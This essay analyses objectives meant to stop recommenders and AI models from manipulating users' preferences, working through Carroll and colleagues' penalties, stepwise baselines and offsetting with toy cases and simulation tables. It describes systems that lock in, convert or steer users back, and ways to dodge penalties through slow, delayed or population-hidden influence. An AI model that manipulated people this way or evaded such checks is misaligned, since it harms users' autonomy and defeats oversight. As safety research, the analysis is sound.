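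(1 − β) · (value now) + β · (value at the start)

At β = 1, the outcome's score depends only on the user's starting preferences, not their present ones. The user still makes the choices, so the system does best if the user keeps choosing what their earlier self liked. Carroll and colleagues warned that blindly optimising this distance would produce a system that actively tries to keep preferences static.

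### People who arrive already influenced

The claim that the system cannot have shaped someone's starting preferences is true only when the system first interacts with that person. Even then, other systems may already have shaped those preferences.

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the record begins. The initial-reward objective then uses converted Bob's ratings, so five steps of exposure score 500 and five steps of leaving him alone score −500. This is so even though he would return to his ordinary state if the system did nothing. If he recovers by chance, the best policy is to convert him again, because ordinary Bob's objections don't count in the objective.

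A distance penalty has the same fault. Its baseline is now converted Bob, so his recovery counts as a deviation at every step. Both methods protect Bob if he arrives in his ordinary state but work against his recovery if he arrives converted.

### The writer's curse

Lock-in at least keeps a person close to their starting preferences. The initial-reward objective can also push a person away from those preferences, which a distance penalty would discourage. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

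Ambitious Derek's evaluations favour poetry, so the best policy is to make him a poet and keep him one. Becoming a poet changes his preferences. He now dislikes the life his earlier self wanted and rates each further step at −10. Those ratings are not part of the objective, so the best policy would be the same even if they were −1,000. This is why Carroll and colleagues say that the objective can be arbitrarily bad by the standard of real-time reward.

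A second, admittedly less plausible example makes the mechanism easier to follow. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, and he then drinks two. His original self would rate that outcome at 0, which is better than the −1 he gives his present situation. His anxious self rates it at −5, because he is worried and still misses his target.

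Another of their examples, a more familiar one, is clickbait, which users at first rate above ordinary news but become disillusioned with after seeing it. A system that scores content by users' first impressions serves clickbait indefinitely. With real-time reward, a system that always plans more than one step ahead avoids clickbait, because the disillusioned users' low ratings count.

One could defend what happens to Derek, since he wanted to be a poet even at the cost of his happiness, and some people would rather achieve something than be comfortable. Carroll and colleagues consider the outcome undesirable, but they describe such verdicts as their own and expect some readers to disagree. The example still refutes the claim that holding the scoring function fixed removes the incentive to change people, because the life that scores best by someone's present standards may be one that changes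 those standards.

### Adding other terms, or recording again

One reply is to use starting preferences only alongside other standards. In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues combined them with present preferences and an estimate of how the user would have changed without the recommender, and described this as "hedging our bets". Another reply is to record the person's preferences again at intervals, so that the baseline changes with them.

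The table shows both applied to the running example, with the total penalty over five steps given in multiples of β. The second row adds an equally weighted penalty for the distance between the viewer's taste and what it would be without the system. The third row instead uses her taste at the previous step as the baseline for each step.

| Baseline | Leave her alone | Hold her at 0 | Push her by 1 each step |
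|---|---|---|---|
| Starting taste only | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Starting taste plus inaction | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| Taste re-recorded every step | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Adding the second term makes the penalty for holding her still equal to the penalty for leaving her alone, so the task reward determines which the system does. If she clicks slightly more with her old taste than with her new one, the system will hold her at the old one. Giving the starting taste the larger weight makes the penalty lower for holding her still again. With squared distances and equal weights, the penalty is smallest when the system lets her change at half her natural speed.

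Re-recording her taste keeps the incentive to push her from growing with time, since any push now reduces the penalty by at most β. The system is still penalised less for holding her taste in place than for leaving her alone. Re-recording also weakens the protection against manipulation, because the penalty for moving her taste from 0 to 10 falls from 30β to 10β.

A more serious problem is that the new record describes a person the system has already affected. If the system has held the viewer at 0 for a year, the next survey will record her taste as 0 and confirm the old baseline. Carroll and colleagues object to periodic retraining on these grounds, because a locked-in person may endorse the lock-in again, as converted Bob would.

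If the system re-reads the person's preferences before every action and plans by the latest reading, it still encourages Derek at first but stops once he is an unhappy poet. It leaves Bob alone while he is in his ordinary state but keeps exposing him once he has been converted. In Bob's case, re-reading can be worse than using a single early record. If he arrives in his ordinary state and something else converts him later, a system that still uses the first record lets him recover, while one that re-reads keeps him converted.

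Philosophers have met the same difficulty in judging nudges, attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. Carroll and colleagues cite L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, who hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgement afterwards. Richard Pettigrew replied that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and proposed that people should approve both before and after. Under his test, people's starting preferences can rule out a nudge but are not the only standard. The test would protect Bob if he arrived in his ordinary state. But if he arrives already converted, he approves of more conspiracy theories both before and after seeing them. He would return to his ordinary state and object only if the system left him alone for a step.

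## Comparing people with how they would have changed anyway

The obvious remedy for lock-in is to work out how the person's preferences would have changed without the system, which is called their *natural preference shift*, and to penalise only departures from it. The argument for this baseline is that designers should be responsible for changes their system causes, but not for those caused by the person's friends.

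If the system leaves the viewer in the running example alone for five steps, the penalty is now 0, compared with 15β under the starting-state baseline. Holding her taste at 0 produces deviations of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and so does pushing it up by 1 at every step, so either policy now loses 15β. As in the Sushi world, the system no longer gains by interfering, because the change also happens in the comparison.

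The new baseline also helps some people who arrive already influenced. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist on his first day, he is compared with how he would be if nobody exposed him to anything further. He would recover after one step, so his recovery no longer counts as a deviation. The baseline doesn't help someone whose conversion would have lasted, because they would have stayed converted without further exposure and their recovery would still count as a deviation.

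### From an all-seeing user to a random feed

"Natural" is hard to define for someone who finds most of their films or news through a feed. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues began with an ideal user who can see all existing content, has the capacity to take it in, and so controls how their own tastes develop. An ordinary feed offers a small, slanted selection, and the slant is part of what changes people's tastes. The ideal user's tastes would change too, but only in response to the full range of content and what the user thought of it.

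Nobody can collect data from such a user, so Carroll and colleagues substituted one who receives random items. A random feed is still a selection, but no policy has picked it for its effect, and on average it gives a fair picture of what is available. This matters because people judge what is available by what their feeds show them. A viewer who sees only crime dramas may conclude that there is little else to watch and adjust her tastes to suit. The paper describes the random feed as an approximation to having no recommender, although random items may change people too.

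This is an inaction baseline, with the random feed as its no-op. The comparison starts at the user's first contact with the system and uses how the same user would have changed if shown only random items from then on. A stepwise baseline would instead restart from the user's current taste at each step.

Carroll and colleagues reason that a designer who cannot say which preference changes are good can still list a few that seem unlikely to do harm, and keep the system close to those. They include natural changes on this basis, without claiming that such changes are good. They accept that no such list will be complete, so the penalty will also apply to harmless changes missing from it.

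To apply the penalty during training, a designer has to estimate a history that never happened, and to do it for each user separately. Simply predicting forward from today would be wrong for existing users, because earlier recommenders have already shaped them and the prediction would treat those effects as natural. The paper's method therefore has two stages:

1. A neural network reads a user's later choices and works backwards to an estimate of the tastes they started with.
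2. Another network takes that estimate and predicts how those tastes would have developed under the random feed.

Both networks learn from logs a platform would already have of what it showed people and what they chose. They also need an assumed rule linking tastes to choices. Predictions of how people would have changed anyway were somewhat less accurate than the other predictions in the paper.

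### Pricing the difference

The deviation measure is the one already described for starting preferences, with any safe preferences in their place:

D = the sum over all steps of (value under the preferences the system induced − value under the safe preferences)

The item in the earlier example was worth 0.4 to the user at the start and is worth 0.9 now, so it added 0.5 to the distance from the starting preferences. If the user would by now have valued it at 0.8 under the random feed, it adds only 0.1 to the distance from the natural preferences, which is the part of the increase that the system caused. Since it is uncertain how the user's preferences would have changed naturally, the formula averages over the courses they might have taken.

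Carroll and colleagues did not rely on the natural baseline alone. They subtracted two penalties from engagement, one for distance from the starting preferences and one for distance from the natural ones. Call the total value of the chosen items E under the user's current preferences, I under their initial preferences and N under their natural preferences. With prices β₁ and β₂ on the two distances, the objective is

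E − β₁(E − I) − β₂(E − N)

and collecting the terms gives

(1 − β₁ − β₂)E + β₁I + β₂N

With both penalties included, the objective is a weighted sum of three valuations of the same items, with weights 1 − β₁ − β₂, β₁ and β₂. In the experiments, the three weights were equal, so each penalty's coefficient was one third. The objective is then a third of E + I + N. Dividing every policy's score by three does not change their ranking, so training can use the plain sum.

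These penalties are strong enough that, when the formula is written this way, two thirds of the weight is on preferences the user may not hold at the time. If the two penalty coefficients added up to more than 1, the system would lose reward whenever people liked what they had chosen.

### A simulation with tastes on a circle

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because the test requires knowing what users really want and no platform has that information. Each simulated user's taste is a point on a circle. Items are points on the same circle, and an item's value to a user is again the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's taste. At each step, the recommender chooses one of six mixes of content, each centred on a different part of the circle, and the user picks an item from the mix.

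The users' tastes start near 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20. They are drawn toward two points on the circle, 80 and 270 degrees, because users there choose less randomly. A perfectly matching item is about 55 times as likely to be picked as an equally common item worth 0 at 270 degrees, but less than 3 times as likely at 80. A recommender can therefore earn more from a user at 270.

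After each step, the users expect later feeds to resemble the latest one, with its most common items even more dominant. Their tastes then drift towards ones that such a feed would satisfy, though their existing tastes keep nine tenths of the weight. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Under this rule, a recommender can change a user's tastes simply by filling the feed with one kind of content until the user finds it convenient to like it.

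Under the random feed, the users stayed fairly spread out and drifted towards 80 degrees, the nearer attractor. An unpenalised recommender trained for long-run engagement moved them the other way, clustering them around 270 degrees. One trained only for the next click had the same effect, but weaker.

The researchers generated 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each to train their model of the users, keeping 2,500 of them back to check its predictions. For the main comparison, they trained and scored the recommenders with the simulated users' true dynamics instead of this model, so that the model's errors would not affect the result. Each score in the table is a total over an interaction, averaged over 1,000 trajectories.

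| Value of the chosen items under | Short horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Short horizon, penalised | Long horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum, as published | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, long-horizon training produced the highest engagement and the lowest sum. By the standards users would have developed under the random feed, the items they chose had negative value. With the penalty, the distance from natural preferences, measured as engagement minus the natural score, fell from 8.58 to 0.71.

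Penalising the long-horizon recommender reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement would not. Engagement was only about 8% lower than with the unpenalised short-horizon recommender. This smaller figure is the relevant one for many platforms, since Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most deployed recommenders were still short-horizon.

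The penalty improved every score of the short-horizon recommender, including engagement, but the sum of its scores remained well below that of the long-horizon recommender. A system that considers one step at a time cannot plan to keep later penalties low, and the paper describes the resulting behaviour as somewhat arbitrary. So the penalty worked best alongside long-range planning, which also creates the incentive to change people.

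### How much the scores prove

The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise this sum, so its rise from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that the training worked but doesn't establish whether users ended up better off. Establishing that would require a measure that played no part in the training, like the hidden performance score in the grid worlds of Krakovna and colleagues. The closest thing in the paper is a set of plots in which the penalised recommender's users end up visibly nearer to their initial and natural tastes.

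The results also don't isolate the effect of the natural baseline, because every penalised recommender in the table had both penalties. The long-horizon one ended with a higher score under initial preferences (6.21) than under the preferences its users actually held (5.28). Geometry may explain this. Suppose a user started at 130 degrees and would by now have drifted to 80, and the recommender could put both the user's taste and the chosen item anywhere.

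| Taste and item both at | Current | Initial | Natural | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 degrees (the engagement-maximising spot) | 1 | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.75 |
| 130 degrees (no change) | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 2.64 |
| 80 degrees (the natural course) | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 2.64 |
| 105 degrees (halfway) | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 2.81 |

The combined objective strongly discourages moving the user to 270. But it scores freezing them at 130 as highly as letting them change naturally, and it gives its highest score to holding them halfway. Without the initial-preferences term, letting them change naturally would score highest. The experiment therefore supports the combined objective as a defence against strong manipulation, but does not show how well the natural baseline would have worked by itself.

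The simulation has other limits, most of which the paper admits. Its designers chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change people, and real platforms may not work that way. The simulated users' tastes depend only on what they expect from the feed, while real users' tastes also depend on their beliefs about the world. No run tested for offsetting, the failure in which an agent penalised against the inaction baseline rescued a vase and then put it back on the belt.

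In a second set of experiments, closer to what a company could do, Carroll and colleagues trained long-horizon recommenders entirely on the learned model of users, then scored them once with the true dynamics and once with the model's estimates.

| Recommender trained on the learned model | Score | True value | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Natural preferences | −1.83 | 1.48 |
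| No penalty | Sum | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised | Natural preferences | 4.43 | 4.41 |
| Penalised | Sum | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty still worked with a learned model. The true sum is 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it, and engagement fell only from 6.40 to 5.48. The model also ranked the two recommenders correctly, but its estimates for the manipulative one were much too favourable. A reviewer relying on those estimates before deployment would have concluded that users' natural selves mildly approved of its recommendations, when in fact those selves would have disliked them. The ranking would help a company choose between the two recommenders, but a company with only the manipulative one might have deployed it.

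### Scoring everything by natural preferences

Carroll and colleagues (2024) restated the idea using DR-MDPs and separated it from the other terms. They define a person's *natural reward evolution* as the probabilities of the sequences of cognitive states the person might go through if the system always took the no-op. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities. This definition of influence includes accidents, so a system that changes someone's views without gaining anything by it has still influenced them.

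Their *natural-shifts objective* scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then:

the sum over steps t, and over cognitive states θ, of P(θ at step t, if the system never acts) · R_θ(what happens at step t)

If a listener left alone has a 70% chance of loving jazz by step 10 and a 30% chance of being indifferent to it, a jazz concert at that step scores 0.7 of what a jazz lover would give it. The score is the same even if the system has turned her against jazz by then. This is the 2022 formula with a weight of 1 on the natural penalty and 0 on the other penalty, so only N remains.

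The natural-shifts objective does remove the lock-in that comes from scoring by starting preferences. If the therapy chatbot's user would soon have begun to question his unhealthy patterns of thought on his own, the objective scores the later sessions by his more sceptical views. The chatbot is then no longer rewarded for encouraging those patterns once he would have changed his mind.

If Bob arrives already converted, the best policy under this comparison is to expose him once and then leave him alone, which is odd but mostly reassuring. The first step is still scored by converted Bob's ratings, because that is who he is when the system starts, so exposing him then earns 100 points. Later steps are scored by the ratings of the ordinary Bob he would have become. Over five steps, the best policy earns 140 points, while exposing him every time earns −300.

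Derek, the would-be poet, does no better under this comparison. Left alone, he would still want to be a poet but would not write, so the system uses ambitious Derek's ratings at every step. The highest-scoring policy is again to make him a poet, and his misery afterwards does not affect the score. Similarly, readers who had only ever received ordinary news would still rate clickbait above it, so the system serves clickbait even to readers who have long been tired of it.

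Scoring by the preferences people would have developed anyway has the same fault as scoring by their starting preferences. The system cannot alter the standard, but it may have to change the person to get the best score. Carroll and colleagues note that this can lead people away from their natural course, which is a strange result for an objective built around that course.

A partial penalty does better, because the person's current preferences keep some weight, but how much better depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose ambitious Derek rates each step as a poet at 10 and each step of his present life at 0, while unhappy Derek rates being a poet at −10, as in the paper. If the penalty on distance from natural preferences has weight β, each step as a poet eventually scores 10β − 10(1 − β), which is positive once β exceeds 0.5. For Bob, each exposure after the first scores 100(1 − β) −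 100β, which falls below the 10 points for leaving him alone once β exceeds 0.45. The penalty therefore protects both men only when β is between 0.45 and 0.5.

The weights used in the 2022 simulation fall outside that range. If Bob arrives in his ordinary state, each man's initial and natural preferences are the same, so the two penalties of one third act as a single penalty of two thirds. With these weights, the system would leave Bob alone and make Derek an unhappy poet. The exact numbers matter little, but the trade-off is general. Raising the penalty makes a system less likely to make people easy to please, but more likely to satisfy preferences they no longer have.

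### Requiring preferences to keep to their natural course

Carroll and colleagues also propose a stricter version, which forbids influence outright. The system maximises real-time reward, but may only use policies under which

P(sequence of cognitive states, given the policy) = P(sequence of cognitive states, if the system never acts)

If the system is barred from influencing people's preferences, the paper's main objection to real-time reward no longer applies. This constraint resembles a penalty so large that no gain could outweigh it.

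The table compares the two objectives on the paper's examples, with Bob starting in his ordinary state.

| Example | Scored by natural preferences | Held to the natural course |
|---|---|---|
| Bob and conspiracy theories | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Derek, who wants to be a poet | Make him an unhappy poet | Leave him alone |
| Readers offered clickbait or news | Clickbait every time | Ordinary news |
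| Diana, tired, with an AI trainer | Do not nudge her | Do not nudge her |
| The man who wants to drink more water | Make him anxious about dehydration | Leave him alone |

Every entry in the last column is the no-op. In the news example, the no-op is serving ordinary news, which Carroll and colleagues treat as the default, though they concede that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. The constraint avoids the two outcomes in the middle column that they judge plainly undesirable, Derek's and the clickbait, but only by ruling out everything useful the system could do.

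These toy examples have only two or three actions, so they exaggerate the problem. A real assistant could book a train or fix a spreadsheet, and some of that work might not affect how a person's preferences would have changed anyway. But the constraint covers the whole cognitive state, including moods and beliefs. If the assistant tells a traveller that her train is late, she now believes something she otherwise would not, so on a strict reading the assistant has broken the constraint. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count a change in belief as a change in what someone wants, but they add that current methods for learning preferences mix the two, and that separating them requires value judgements.

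The constraint is too loose in one respect. It applies to probabilities, so it can permit a system to decide people's tastes at random. Suppose a listener, left alone, would come to love either jazz or folk, with equal chances. A system could toss a coin and then give her whichever taste the coin selected. The probabilities would be unchanged, so by the paper's definition the system would not have influenced her.

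The drawback of a strict constraint is clearest when all of a person's possible selves agree that a change would be good. In another of the paper's examples, Taylor cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an assistant could talk Taylor into either career. All of Taylor's possible selves, including the undecided one, agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome. But Taylor would stay undecided without help, so the constraint forbids the assistant from helping. The natural-shifts objective allows the help because undecided Taylor wants a way out, though the same looseness allows the system to harm Derek.

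Under either objective, a system also gives up on improving a person's preferences beyond what would have happened anyway. The natural course may be bad. If someone is sliding into a gambling habit without any system's influence, the constraint would stop an assistant from interrupting it.

Language models raise a further difficulty because a chatbot has no obvious equivalent of the random feed. Random replies would be useless to the person and would not resemble life without the chatbot. When Carroll and colleagues matched existing training methods to their objectives in 2024, only two research proposals corresponded to natural shifts, one of them their own from 2022. The usual method for language models, training on people's judgements of their replies, came closest either to scoring everything by the person's final preferences or to considering one reply at a time. Carroll and colleagues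 left tests with real human data to future work.

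## Comparing one step at a time, and the incentive to change people back

A penalty based on natural preferences compares a person with how they would have developed without the system from their first contact onward, so the system is penalised for a lasting change at every later step. Once it has collected its reward, the system can reduce later penalties by changing the person back, much as the agent in the Vase world put the rescued vase back on the belt.

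Suppose a tutoring system has a pupil whose interest in chemistry starts at 0. Like the viewer's taste, her interest rises by 1 at each step without help. In step 1, the tutor gives a lesson that raises it by a further 3. She enrols in a course as a result, and the tutor receives a single reward of 12 points. Over five steps her interest goes 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, compared with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 if the tutor had done nothing. If deviation is measured as the absolute difference between the two, the tutor loses 3β at every step, or 15β in total. If the tutor instead reverses the lesson's effect in step 2 with a push of −3, her interest returns to its natural course and the tutor loses only 3β.

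The table gives the tutor's total score over five steps with β at 1.

| Tutor's behaviour | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Never teach | 0 | 0 |
| Teach, and leave the lesson alone | 12 − 15 = −3 | 12 − 3 = 9 |
| Teach, then undo the lesson | 12 − 3 = 9 | 12 − 6 = 6 |

Under the inaction baseline, undoing the lesson reduces the penalty by 12β, so for any positive β it scores higher than leaving the lesson alone. The reduction grows with the length of the relationship and is 297β over 100 steps.

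The incentive is weaker for effects that fade. If half of the pupil's extra interest wore off at each step, the tutor's penalty for leaving the lesson's effect alone would total about 5.8β over five steps, and undoing it would reduce that by only 2.8β. Bob is the extreme case, since he returns to his ordinary state as soon as the system stops exposing him to conspiracy theories, so the system has nothing to undo. How quickly real preferences fade is an empirical question.

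### A stepwise penalty for preferences

The stepwise inaction baseline removes the tutor's reason to undo the lesson. For preferences, the deviation at each step could be

d = | E[next preference, given the history and the system's action] − E[next preference, given the same history and a no-op] |

E is the expected value, an average over the ways the person might react. The history includes everything the system has done so far, so the comparison starts from the person as they are now. In the pupil's case, d is the size of the latest push. The tutor loses 3β for the lesson and would lose another 3β for undoing it.

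This formula is constructed by applying the baseline of Krakovna and colleagues to a person. The 2022 penalties of Carroll and colleagues use as their baseline either the person's starting preferences or a natural course that runs from first contact. None of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared in 2024 uses a stepwise inaction baseline. The figures for the stepwise penalty in this section are worked examples, not experimental results.

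The stepwise penalty keeps the main advantage of the natural baseline. Leaving the viewer alone incurs no penalty, because her taste also rises by 1 under the no-op. Holding her taste at 0 incurs a penalty of β at every step. The penalty also works when Bob arrives already converted. A no-op would return him to his ordinary state, so every exposure that keeps him converted counts as a deviation, no matter who converted him.

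A designer could build most of a stepwise comparison from parts that Carroll and colleagues have already trained. One of their networks predicts a user's next preferences from the content they have seen and the choices they have made. The designer could run it twice, once with the content the recommender is about to show and once with a random feed, and compare the two predictions. This comparison starts from the user's real history and looks one step ahead, whereas the natural baseline requires the designer to infer what the user was like at the start and then simulate everything since. Carroll and colleagues point out that their method recovers only the user's initial preferences, not the rest of their initial state of mind, which makes the simulated history less accurate.

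But a single recommendation may change a person by less than the prediction error. If the designer makes the system ignore differences that small, the system can change people by any amount in small enough steps.

### Slow, delayed and permanent influence

Even with perfect predictions, squaring the difference to discourage large pushes lets a system reduce its penalty by influencing a person slowly. A single push of 3 has a penalty of 9β, while five pushes of 0.6 move the person just as far for a total penalty of 5 × 0.36β = 1.8β. Splitting the change into a hundred equal pushes reduces the total to 0.09β. With the absolute difference, the total is 3β however the system divides the change.

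Under the inaction baseline, squaring does less harm. The gradual route incurs a penalty of 19.8β over the first five steps, compared with 45β for the single push, but both incur 9β at every step after that. Going slowly lets the system delay part of the penalty but not avoid it.

The stepwise penalty also misses delayed influence, which is a more serious gap. Suppose that in step 1 the recommender introduces the viewer to a fan club. This doesn't change her taste during that step, but from step 2 onwards the club's members make it rise by 2 at each step instead of 1. Her taste goes 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, and by step 5 it is 4 higher than it would have been. The stepwise penalty is 0 throughout, because the introduction has no effect on her taste in step 1, and from step 2 onwards she would be in the fan club whether or not the recommender took its latest action. The inaction baseline gives a total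 penalty of 10β.

Inaction rollouts would detect this if they extended far enough into the future. In step 1, the gaps between the simulated futures with and without the fan club are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10. But simulating a person is difficult. When Carroll and colleagues used their learned model to score a manipulative recommender, the model's estimates were much too favourable. A similar error in the rollouts would make the penalty for delayed manipulation too small.

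The stepwise penalty's main strength also creates another weakness. Because it counts each change once, the tutor has no reason to undo the lesson, but a system can also keep profiting from a permanent change after a single penalty. If Bob never recovered but gave the same ratings as before, a β of 90 would still be enough to make conversion unprofitable under the inaction baseline, because the penalty recurs along with the gains. Under the stepwise baseline, the system loses β once and then collects 100 points a step. Even with β at 1,000, conversion is profitable if the interaction lasts at least 14 steps.

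The rollouts of Krakovna and colleagues would not help here, because they average the difference between the two futures, so a permanent change of 1 still counts as about 1. Adding up the differences over all remaining steps would work better. Converting Bob at the start of a 14-step interaction would then count as 14, and a β of 90 would again be enough. The lesson would have a penalty of 15β, as it does under the inaction baseline, but undoing it in step 2 would add another 12β instead of removing that amount. The designer would need to decide how far into the future to count, since the total for a permanent change grows without limit.

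### Would the 2022 penalty change people back?

Carroll and colleagues did not test whether their 2022 penalties cause offsetting, so this can only be inferred from the formula. If the only penalty is on distance from natural preferences, with weight β, each item a user chooses scores (1 − β) times its value under the user's current preferences plus β times its value under their natural preferences.

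Suppose a user's taste has moved 90 degrees around the circle from its natural course. The system can steer the user back, or it can leave their taste where it is and serve the person they would have been. The table gives the score of one item with β at 0.5, assuming for simplicity that the system picks the item itself.

| Response | Value now | Natural value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the user's present taste | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
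| Serve the person they would have been | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Serve something halfway between | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Steer them back, then serve the natural taste | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Once the system has steered the user back, it scores 0.29 more per step than the best it could do without doing so. The incentive is strongest when the two tastes have equal weight. It disappears at β = 0, when the system can serve the present taste, and at β = 1, when it can serve the natural taste and ignore the present one. With two thirds of the weight on the safe preferences, as in the 2022 experiments, the gain is about 0.25 per step if the initial and natural tastes are the same.

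Whether this is enough depends on how long steering takes. If the user gave the system no score while it was steering them, the system would need about two and a half steps afterwards to make up for each step of steering. So the incentive mainly affects long relationships. It's also stronger than it appears in the table, because users in the actual simulation choose for themselves from a mix of items. A user whose taste has moved will tend to pick what they like now, which makes it harder to serve their natural taste without first changing them back.

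Unlike the tutor, which receives one reward and then has a reason to clean up, a recommender earns engagement at every step. If the engagement from moving a user away from their natural course outweighs the penalty, the engagement from keeping them there usually does too. A recommender with this penalty therefore has little reason to change someone and then change them back, unless it also earns one-off rewards such as a sale. The users it would steer back are mostly those who moved for some other reason. The formula doesn't distinguish between a user whom an earlier recommender manipulated and one who found a documentary in their feed and took up astronomy.

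Errors in the baseline could weaken the incentive to steer users back. During training, the method re-estimates each user's initial preferences at every step from the user's choices so far. If the network underestimates the recommender's influence, it will count some tastes the recommender created as part of the user's initial preferences. The estimated natural course of the user's preferences would then move towards the manipulated one, which would shrink both the penalty and the incentive.

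The published plots don't establish whether the penalised recommender would change people back. In them, its users end up close to their initial and natural tastes, but their tastes may never have shifted far. A better test would start with users whose tastes another recommender had already changed, and record whether the penalised one changed them back.

The strict constraint that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2024 does rule out changing someone and then changing them back, because it applies to the whole sequence of cognitive states. A pupil who gained an interest in chemistry and then lost it has been through a different sequence from one who never had the interest, even if both end up in the same state.

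### Balancing one user against another

Nobody can observe how a particular user would have changed without the recommender. A company might therefore compare populations, and check that jazz and folk each have as many fans as they would have had without it. The recommender could pass this check while changing every user's tastes. Suppose Ann would have come to like jazz and Ben folk, but Ann clicks more as a folk fan and Ben clicks more as a jazz fan. If the recommender swaps their tastes, both click more, and the population still contains one fan of each genre.

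A mathematical example shows how much a population comparison can hide. Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, model each opinion as a number that depends on the user's initial opinion, their current one and the system's recommendation. In the relevant case, the recommender draws one recommendation at random for each user and repeats it forever. The user's opinion settles at

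w · (initial opinion) + (1 − w) · (recommendation)

where w, between 0 and 1, measures how firmly users hold on to their initial opinions. The initial opinions and the recommendations follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ. The average squared change in a user's opinion is then 2(1 − w)²σ².

As w approaches 0, the final opinions have the same bell curve as the initial ones, so a survey of the population would show no change. Yet the average squared change in a user's opinion approaches 2σ², which is also the average squared difference between two people picked at random from the original population. By this measure, users end up as far from their own earlier opinions as from a stranger's.

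The example has no real users, and its recommender faces no penalty. The match also depends on the recommendations having the same distribution as the initial opinions. Lanzetti and colleagues also simulated 5,000 users whose opinions started between 0 and 2, with recommendations centred on 0. Most users' opinions fell, which shifted the distribution. So a population comparison can detect a push in one direction but can miss pushes in opposite directions.

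The 2022 method of Carroll and colleagues is safer in this respect, because it estimates a natural course for each user from that user's own history. If Ann and Ben have different histories, Ben's taste can't justify Ann's new one. But if their histories are identical, the method gives Ann the same chances as Ben of coming to like jazz or folk, so it can't detect whether the recommender has swapped their tastes.

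The 2022 distance can also cancel out across users because it can be negative. An item worth 0.9 to Ann now and 0.4 to her natural self adds 0.5 to the distance. If another item is worth 0.4 to Ben now and 0.9 to his natural self, it subtracts 0.5, and the average is 0 although both users' preferences have shifted. In the published results, the penalised long-horizon recommender scored 5.28 under its users' current preferences and 6.21 under their initial ones, a total distance of −0.93. Taking the absolute value of each user's distance before averaging would stop the distances from cancelling out across users.

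The stepwise formula has the same problem if the designer averages too early. Pushes of 3 and −3 on two viewers give a penalty of 6β if the designer measures each viewer separately, but no penalty if the designer averages their tastes first. The penalty can also disappear with a single viewer. If a video is equally likely to move her taste by 3 or by −3, her *expected* taste is the same as after a no-op, so the formula gives no penalty. Averaging the distances between her possible tastes and the no-op taste would fix this when the no-op outcome is certain. When that outcome is also uncertain, the designer has to compare two ranges of possible tastes.

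### When changing someone back is wanted

Designers sometimes want offsetting. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, which Krakovna posted under her forum name (Vika, 2020), gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. It should close the door behind it so that strangers can't walk in. Under the stepwise baseline it has no reason to close it, because after one step the open door is part of the baseline.

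Inaction rollouts don't solve this, as another of the post's examples shows. An agent has to accelerate to reach its destination, and further along the road a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. If the agent did nothing after accelerating, it would hit the pedestrian, so the rollout penalises it for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. Once the car is moving, the collision is the default outcome, so driving on adds no further penalty, while braking probably does. Armstrong commented under the post that this makes the stepwise penalty time-inconsistent. A plan that includes braking can look best before the agent sets off but not once it is on the road.

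The fan club example works the same way. Suppose the recommender could act in step 2 to hold the viewer's drift at 1 from step 3 onwards, perhaps by telling her why it suggested the club. Her taste at step 5 would then be only 1 above its natural course, instead of 4. With summed rollouts, the recommender has already been penalised 10β for the introduction and would be penalised another 6β for the correction, so it does better to leave her alone. Under the inaction baseline, the correction reduces the total penalty from 10β to 4β.

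Vika proposes that an agent should undo an effect unless the effect is part of its task. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should close it again. Taking the vase off the belt is the task itself, so the agent should not put it back. In their slides, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) likewise call offsetting desirable for effects that were only instrumental and undesirable for the consequences of completing a task.

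This rule works much less well for people, because whether an effect was part of the task is a poor guide to whether the person would want it reversed. If the tutor's task is to get the pupil onto a course, her interest in chemistry is only a means to that end, like the open door, and the rule requires the tutor to remove it. Most people would say the interest is now hers. Conversely, if an advertising system's task is to make someone want a product, the desire is part of the task, so the rule requires the system to leave it in place even if the system created it by deception.

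Reversing a change in a person can itself also do harm. An agent can close a door without deceiving anyone, but a system that tries to restore someone's old preferences may have to manipulate that person again. Telling a customer that an earlier claim was false gives her a reason to reconsider. Showing her content selected to make her lose interest may have the same effect on her preferences, and therefore on the penalty, without giving her one. She may also have acted on her new preference in the meantime, by changing jobs or making friends, so that her old preferences no longer suit her life.

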